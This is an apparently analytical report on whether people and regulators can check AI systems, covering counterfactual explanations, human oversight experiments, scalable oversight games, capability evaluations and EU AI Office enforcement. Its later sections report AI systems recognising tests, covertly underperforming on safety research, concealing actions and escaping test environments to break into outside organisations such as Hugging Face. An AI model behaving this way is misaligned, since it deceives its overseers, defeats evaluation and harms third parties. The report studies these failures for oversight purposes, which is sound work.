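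Asking the model what would have changed its decision would take less effort than all this testing, and the answer would look just like a test result. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checks whether such answers are correct.

Researchers had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million given its area and its number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could record a model's prediction for every one. They then asked the model to change an input so that its prediction would flip, and compared its answer with the smallest change that would have flipped it.

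The models' changes usually flipped the prediction, but only because they were very large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but in 46% of the cases where it had to make a house expensive, it proposed the largest house the data allowed, with 10,000 square feet and four floors. This is like telling the applicant that the company would have interviewed her if she had thirty years' experience and a doctorate. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models mostly made changes that were too small to flip the prediction. For predictions of people's income, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36% on average. More capable models did no better overall, and no model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time.

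Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the changes proposed by larger models were more likely to alter their own decisions. The study did not require the models to find the smallest change, which may be why size mattered more there.

Better models also help when the decision follows written rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) found this with 20 models and seven sets of rules, some of them for American welfare benefits. In one example, a family applying for public housing had too much money and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified it. A model correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit. If the family had spent the money and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

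Among explanations that fully covered at least one true reason for refusal, 37% cited facts that the person could not have changed in any way that led to success. The best commercial models avoided this problem in 92% to 99% of cases with several reasons for refusal, but averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons. Following the advice exactly worked even less often. When 13 mostly small models wrote directly to the person, their advice worked for 8% to 56% of explanations, depending on the model.

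Arunkumar V recommends working out the reasons from the rules and using the model only to put them into words. When he supplied all the reasons this way, three small models gave usable explanations 95% of the time on average. A benefits office could adopt this method right away. The hiring tool has no written rules, so the company would have to find the reasons by testing edited CVs.

### Checking an answer without following the reasoning

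People can sometimes verify the work of a more capable system without knowing how it reached its answer. The clearest cases are in mathematics. By July 2026, people working with the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another map of this kind must reverse the first.

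A mathematician can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating the map's Jacobian determinant and confirming that two different inputs produce the same output, so the map cannot be reversed. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Nobody has to trust the model or understand how it found the map, because these checks are enough to justify the result.

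Chess offers a less clear-cut case of people learning from a superhuman system. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, taught itself the game and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap: concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its internal workings for ideas rare in human play and kept those that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried again with new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often the second time.

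The grandmasters learned from the positions without a description of every calculation, or even an explanation in words. This suggests that people can learn some superhuman knowledge if someone selects the right examples. But four players are a small sample, and they had spent their lives studying chess. An ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same positions, and most recruiters and job applicants are closer to the club player than to the grandmasters.

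### Whether hiring and credit decisions can be checked

Parts of a hiring decision are almost as easy to check as the counterexample. The applicant can see at once whether the tool misread a date or missed her experience with the planning software. She can also judge whether that software is relevant to the job. Courts and equality bodies have assessed reasons like these for decades without knowing what the manager was thinking.

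The prediction itself is much harder to check. A lender finds out whether its borrowers repay, so it can test the model on them as a group. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default. But the lender never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, and the logistics company will never see how the rejected applicant would have performed as a warehouse planner. An individual prediction is also almost impossible to refute, since a borrower given a 5% chance of default may default even if that estimate was correct.

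A lender could approve a few randomly chosen people whom the model rejected and see how many repay. An employer could interview some low-scoring applicants, but that is a weaker test if the tool predicts performance better than interviews do. The employer would have to hire some of them and see how they perform. Most companies will be reluctant to do that for the sake of an explanation, though it would also show them whether the tool was screening out good applicants.

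Suppose the tool passes every such test but relies on a pattern that no recruiter would recognize as a reason, perhaps some combination of job titles and the order in which the applicant held them. One could defend using it the way doctors defend drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, by pointing to careful trials that show they work. The comparison is fair on accuracy, but a patient takes a drug for her own benefit and can refuse it, whereas the rejected applicant loses out because of a prediction that benefits the employer.

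Good average results would not answer her complaint either. A career break might predict that she will leave within two years and still be an unlawful reason to reject her. This is why *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* is right to insist on justification.

Employers could avoid the problem by allowing a tool to use only factors they are prepared to defend. The tool would probably be somewhat less accurate, which would hurt some good applicants whom the unexplained pattern would have favored. For jobs and loans this still seems a reasonable trade, particularly while the tools' accuracy on rejected people remains largely unknown. The choice would be harder in medicine, where patients could die because a system is less accurate.

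### When a false explanation is convincing

A company could also use a model to write the justification. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. They did not study explanations of decisions, but a company that asked such a system to make a rejection sound reasonable would probably get a convincing letter whether or not the rejection was reasonable.

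Making explanations look more sensible can make them less accurate. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, one way of prompting led models to propose smaller changes that focused more on the evidence people considered important. Those changes were less likely to alter the models' decisions, so a reader judging by plausibility alone would have preferred the less accurate explanations.

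A second opinion from another model helps only if the question is a good one. Arunkumar V had three models rate explanations of refusals. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a score of at least four out of five, and these scores did little to show which explanations would help. But when asked whether acting on the explanation would reverse the decision, the best of the three models separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly. The same change of question should help people too, because they would be making a prediction that someone can test instead of giving their impression of the text.

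The applicant should therefore ask the company which edited versions of her CV it ran through the system, how many times it ran each one, and what they scored. Article 86 does not clearly entitle her to those results. But a company that tells her what would have changed the decision needs them, because without them it has no good way to know whether its explanation is true.

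## Can a human overseer correct a more capable system?

If the logistics company's hiring tool falls under the high-risk rules, the company will have to assign someone to oversee it from December 2027, with the power to disregard, override or stop it. Suppose that person is the recruiter. Her oversight protects applicants only if she can notice the tool's mistakes, judge those cases better than the tool did, and step in before the mistakes do harm. She may not be able to do any of this reliably if the tool ranks candidates better than any recruiter.

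### Time to act

In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the United States. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for the driver to use their full authority to take over.

A recruiter has more time to intervene, because a CV can wait a few days without serious harm. But reviewing 400 CVs at three minutes each would take her 20 hours, and the company bought the tool to avoid that work. The company will be tempted to give her just enough time to approve what the tool recommends. AI agents that send messages or make purchases on their own are more like the car, because they can finish a task before anyone has read what they are doing.

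### Noticing a mistake

Automation bias takes two forms. People may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents that rely on human oversight and concluded that the evidence did not support them. In one of Green's examples, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. He also cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system.

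The AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a software provider can warn a recruiter about automation bias, but her employer decides how many CVs she must review in an afternoon.

Most of Green's evidence predates today's language models. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a more recent University of Washington experiment that avoided relying on outdated models by simulating the AI. Participants chose three people to interview from five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. They first chose without help, then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race. Their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions. A better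 model might make fewer biased suggestions, but nothing in the experiment suggests that people would notice the remaining ones.

The European Commission's research service ran a larger test with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of these people as employees or borrowers. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their choices had performed.

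Some professionals decided alone, and others had advice from one of two tools. The "generic" tool used gender and nationality in its predictions, while the "fair" tool did not. The researchers told those with a tool which one it was and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic tool as the fair one. Without a tool, they somewhat favored women. With the fair tool this preference disappeared, and with the generic tool, which strongly favored men, they discriminated against women.

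Yet even when a tool rated one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the tool's advice, but on average those with a tool earned no more than those without. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance "algorithm aversion", the opposite of automation bias. The professionals still followed the generic tool often enough to pass on its discrimination.

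These were simple statistical tools that did little more than add up numbers, but the experiment shows that an overseer doesn't always need to predict better than the system. In the researchers' checks, the generic hiring tool was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%. A recruiter who refused to let gender count would have predicted slightly less well and still been right to refuse. She only needed to recognize that gender was an unacceptable reason, and the researchers had told her where to look. The professionals still passed the discrimination on, which is the most discouraging result for Article 14.

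### When overruling makes decisions worse

Suppose the tool makes yes-or-no decisions and the recruiter reviews every one. The tool alone is right in a share *a* of cases. The recruiter reverses a share *c* of its mistakes, which is good, and a share *f* of its correct decisions, which is not. Then:

accuracy after review = a + c(1 − a) − fa

Her review helps only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces, which means c(1 − a) must be greater than fa. As the tool improves, she has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions that she could wrongly reverse. The table covers 1,000 decisions, on the assumption that she reverses half of the mistakes and a tenth of the correct decisions.

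| Tool's accuracy alone | Mistakes she corrects | Correct decisions she spoils | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 150 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 78% |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 86% |
| 98% | 10 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 89.2% |

The recruiter is equally skilled in every row, but she raises the weakest tool's accuracy by eight percentage points and lowers the best tool's by almost nine. To improve on the best tool, she would have to overturn no more than about 1% of its correct decisions while still catching half of its mistakes.

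Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

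Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment, while people who are bad at it have to guess when to overrule the AI.

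The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyze 420 papers containing 1,955 results. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the results could be used for the second comparison, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the figures are probably a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Unless people have improved as quickly as the models, though, the shortfall is more likely to have grown than shrunk.

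Explanations might help overseers choose when to intervene, but the evidence conflicts. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, while the 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Differences in the tasks or in the quality of the explanations may account for the conflict, but these averages can't show which.

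Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who lowers it slightly could still be worth having if she catches the few mistakes that would ruin someone's life. She may also have information the system lacks. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer might learn over the phone that a borrower missed two payments because her bank had mistakenly frozen her account.

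This is a good argument for letting an overseer intervene only when she has information the system lacks, since she should then overturn few correct decisions. It is a weaker argument for letting her overrule the system whenever she disagrees. Green describes American judges who often detained defendants despite a computer's recommendation to release them, and who tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

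### Two results from medicine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work through a case like a panel of doctors, asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% right and the physicians 47%.

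The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally give the hardest cases to specialists or a team. The study was also a simulation and, as EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), did not establish how patients would fare.

Microsoft compared physicians with the AI but did not test physicians overseeing it. Accuracy on the hard cases would have stayed at 36% if the physicians had insisted on their own diagnosis whenever they disagreed with the AI, and would have been 83%, the same as the AI alone, if they had always deferred to it. To do better than the AI, they would have had to recognize some of the 17% of cases it got wrong while accepting nearly all of its correct diagnoses, and the study contains no evidence that they could.

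A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had a more encouraging result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each image, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and scored each image from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

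Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Slightly fewer women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), though this difference could easily be due to chance. An earlier analysis found that the radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

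Radiologists with AI therefore did better than radiologists without it. But no women had their images read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI or held it back. It is evidence that a well-organized combination of people and AI can improve on what people did before, but it doesn't prove that people can correct a more capable system.

Part of that organization was a sensible division of labor, in which at least one radiologist saw every image and the AI directed extra attention to the women most likely to have cancer. At the logistics company, by contrast, the recruiter never sees the applicants the tool may have wrongly rejected. The company could borrow the Swedish design by having one recruiter skim every CV and a second recruiter read those near the cut-off. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled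 different parts of a task, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

Radiologists also get feedback. When they call a woman back for further tests, they can find out whether she had cancer and learn which of the AI's warnings to take seriously. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment complained that they never learned whether their own choices or the tool's had been right. Without that information, they had no way to get better at overruling the tool.

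Another advantage of screening is that doctors can often check later whether the result was right. The Swedish researchers followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that screening had missed. An employer can't check its rejections of applicants this way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI flags something in an image. Choosing a warehouse planner seems closer to open-ended diagnosis than to these tasks.

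Even the Swedish result may not last. The radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced, and they had gained much of that experience before AI took over part of the reading. Green notes that automating part of a job can erode the skills needed for the rest. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the AI's mistakes may need to have them keep reading some images without it.

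### Using AI to oversee stronger AI

If people cannot check a system on their own, they could use other AI systems to help. Researchers call this scalable oversight. In one version, a trusted but weaker model checks a stronger one that people do not yet trust. If the stronger model passes, it helps to check a still stronger one, and so on. In the hiring example, a second model could read all 400 CVs and show the recruiter the 20 scores that look most surprising.

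Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well this would work as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the opponent's score in a game exceeds the overseer's by *D* points, the overseer's chance of winning is:

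p = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A gap of 400 points gives a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9%. However, a model that is generally more capable is not always better at a particular game by the same amount. Engels and colleagues therefore estimated how each model's skill as overseer and as opponent rose with its general ability. From this they calculated the overseer's chances against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability:

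| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two arguing models is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that a model has deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The chance of successful oversight falls further as the capability gap grows. These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate models. Adding more models makes each gap smaller but also adds more checks, all of which have to succeed. Three independent checks that each work 90% of the time would all work only 73% of the time.

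In the Debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the Backdoor Code game, extra ability helped the model hiding the flaw much more than the model looking for it. Developers could therefore try to make oversight more like Debate, for instance by having a model argue for its answer against an opponent.

The results come from simplified games between early 2025 models that researchers had instructed to deceive or escape. Ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch, since a hiring tool that misreads a date does nothing to hide the error. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so the greater danger in hiring is that the checking model repeats the tool's error. The recruiter would then see two systems agree and have even less reason to open the CV.

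People could also reserve their effort for a few important decisions. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes this for software that AI agents write. Automatic checks would cover as many individual changes as possible, while accountable people would have the final say on the much rarer decisions behind those changes. A recruiter working this way would decide what the tool may take into account and where to set the cut-off, rather than try to rescore 400 CVs. Somebody would also have to decide whether to use the tool at all.

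### Deciding whether to use the system

A person can still switch off a chess program that beats them every game. Much of the pessimism about human oversight concerns people who correct a system's individual decisions, which requires skill at the task. Deciding where an organization may use a system, and when it must stop using it, instead takes authority and evidence about results.

Green wants governments to rely on this kind of oversight instead. Before a public agency could use an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify doing so in writing and provide evidence that its staff could oversee the algorithm. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval to go ahead. If an algorithm is so unreliable that staff must constantly overrule it, Green thinks the agency should improve it or abandon it. He also objects that current policies let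 leaders choose a bad system and then blame the junior employee who failed to correct it.

The fundamental rights assessment in Article 27 is a modest step in this direction, but the deployers that must carry it out do not have to provide evidence that their human oversight works or get anyone's approval.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, notes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He borrows from democratic theory the principle that institutions should be designed on the assumption that officials cannot simply be trusted. He distinguishes overseers who take part in a decision from those who check afterwards, for example by examining the system's logs, and wants safeguards against the failings of both.

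At the logistics company, the recruiter takes part in the decision and is under pressure to fill the job. Someone outside her department could check the results every month, including the cases in which she overruled the tool. Suppose the tool put forward 10% of applicants without a career break and 4% of those with one. The person checking could suspend the tool until the software firm had explained the difference, without needing to know who would make the best warehouse planner. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance, based on Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment.

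This seems the most promising way to oversee a system that is better at its task than its overseers, and Article 14 leaves room for it by requiring that overseers be able to decide not to use a system. But monthly figures can reveal a pattern and still may not help the one applicant whose CV the tool misread. The power to stop the system also weakens as an organization comes to depend on it. If the company has let go of everyone who could screen 400 CVs, suspending the tool means leaving jobs unfilled, so managers will look hard for reasons to keep using it.

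Whoever holds this power must also be able to detect the harm. Pass rates would reveal that a hiring tool penalizes career breaks, because nothing would make the tool behave differently while it was being measured. They would be much less useful for a model that could detect when it was being tested and behaved well only during tests.

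## Can authorities check the developers of such systems?

The developer of the planned model must test it before release, decide whether its risks are acceptable and justify that decision to the AI Office. The officials who read the justification don't have to be as capable as the model, but they do need two things that are becoming harder to get: tests difficult enough to show what the model can do, and some assurance that it behaved during the tests as it would elsewhere.

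### When the tests are too easy

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has the model attempt them. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply the chance falls, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

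To estimate *h* well, testers need plenty of tasks that the model fails, and they are running short of them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If *k* is 1, the model has an 18% chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours if its horizon is 5.3 hours, and a 73% chance if its horizon is 66 hours. An official would learn very little from that range about whether the model could carry out a day's worth of hacking unaided.

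Harder tests are expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing them. At the current rate of doubling, models' time horizon (the length of tasks they can complete) would grow from 27 hours to more than 32 in about a month.

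*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model could therefore move from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The Code calls for developers to forecast when their models will reach the next tier of risk, and a forecast that treats every doubling of the time horizon as equally difficult could be wrong by months.

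All of this concerns tasks with checkable answers. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, newer models such as Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task within a year. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Manipulation and loss of control, two of the four risks that every signatory to the Code must examine, seem closer to these tasks than to a programming problem where the code either runs or doesn't.

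### When the model may know it is a test

Even a sufficiently hard test can give misleading results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could release a model without discovering a dangerous ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

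The Code directs developers to minimize this risk, but outsiders have few ways to confirm that they have. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR gained further confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading.

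Models leave things out of their written reasoning, as the experiments with planted hints showed, and the checklist relied on the company to know the truth and report it. METR expected the approach to need considerable further work before it could cope with more capable models. The approach was still much better than a test score alone, because a company that gives a false answer has made a statement that someone can later disprove.

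### Judging a safety argument

Even if the developer's tests are good and its answers are honest, someone at the AI Office still has to decide whether the safeguards are likely to work, and could be tempted to ask another AI model.

In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well models judge AI-safety research by asking them which safety proposal was better in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two of them scored near chance and one scored below it.

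With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The best model's result is therefore barely distinguishable from guessing, and the below-chance score in the rerun may be bad luck. The test also used research proposals, which contain less evidence than a report on a finished model. Still, these results give no reason to think that the AI Office could leave this judgment to a model. The human score is also discouraging, since it implies that people would disagree with the experts' labels about a quarter of the time.

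The AI Office needs experienced people who can question a developer's staff and examine the evidence themselves. Very few such people work for a regulator, and the rest can usually get access to a developer only if it invites them.

### Outside evaluators

In autumn 2026 two developers invited some independent evaluators to work inside their companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

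In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Redactions can hide much of the evidence behind an assessment, as an early example shows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but have to trust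 METR about what it shows.

Outside evaluation is a real improvement on trusting the developer. But these evaluators are less independent than bank examiners, because a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose METR, which now has a strong interest in staying on good terms with the two companies. An evaluator that published something very damaging might worry about not being invited back.

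The AI Office is considering whether to build on the idea. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announced an online workshop for January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work inside a developer over an extended period. The Office wants advice on who should qualify, whether a regulator should grade the evaluators, and whether they should see models that the company uses only internally. It also asks on what grounds a developer might delay or redact a report, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period. Rotation and cooling-off periods are common among financial auditors and would address the worry about invitations.

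The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an earlier workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators more generally. The Code allows developers to skip outside evaluation if they can't find a suitable evaluator, and a clear standard for who counts as qualified would make it harder for them to use that exemption.

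### What the AI Office can do

Unlike an invited evaluator, the AI Office can insist, because it exercises the Commission's powers over model developers.

| Article | Power | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | The Commission alone enforces the model duties | National authorities can ask it to act |
| 89 | Monitor developers, including how well they follow a code of practice | None |
| 90 | Receive a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel | The panel must give reasons |
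| 91 | Demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint experts to do so, with access that can include source code | Information is insufficient to judge compliance, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce systemic risk needs serious concerns arising from an evaluation |
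| 94 | None (this article protects developers' procedural rights) | Not applicable |
| 101 | Fine a developer | The breach must be intentional or negligent |

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the model duties, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to a model or disobeying an order under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer has the right to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before being fined, and can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice.

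The AI Office would probably escalate in stages. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a company that ignores a first request receives a second, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission can also talk to a developer informally before using its stronger powers. Under Article 93, it can make a developer's commitments to reduce a risk binding instead of continuing a case.

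Articles 91 to 93 give the AI Office no power to search a developer's offices, although it can inspect the premises of companies whose AI systems it supervises. So when it investigates a model, it has to know what to ask for. An official can demand every record of models leaving their test environment, but the company will have no record of an escape that nobody there noticed.

The scientific panel is meant to help the AI Office ask better questions. The Commission appointed its independent experts in June 2026. They send alerts and advise on enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes their plans to work on evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, dangerous weapons and loss of control. They first met in person on 23 November, so they have only begun to help.

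The AI Office's safety unit had about 38 people in mid-2026. For comparison, METR credits 11 contributors with its November update on capabilities alone. The AI Office can appoint outside experts to test a model, but it would draw on the same small group of specialists that developers are now inviting in. Those who already work inside OpenAI or Anthropic may be hard to use for checking those companies.

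### The summer of 2026

The AI Office's first serious test began before the office had any powers. In late May, OpenAI saw models escaping their isolated test environment and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

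In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest figures, reporting that more than 700 agents escaped OpenAI's internal controls, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that it has found. A highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

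Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Faisal reports that the company found three escapes, involving Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, and that the models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and notified the organizations four days later.

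Three escapes in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If every run had carried the same risk, a developer that performed 1,000 runs would have had only a 2% chance of seeing an escape. But the risk varied, because the models could get out only when someone had left a connection open. That makes the figure more worrying, since a test in a properly sealed environment would have found no escapes and would not have shown what the models would do if the seal failed.

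Experts disagree more about the legal consequences of the Hugging Face incident than about its seriousness. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created by the UN General Assembly, found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents.

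### How the AI Office responded

The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August and first used them in the last week of that month. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office had sent formal requests to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protected their models against theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

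OpenAI filed a serious-incident report about Hugging Face. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that the Act required one, while *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with the company, and that the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

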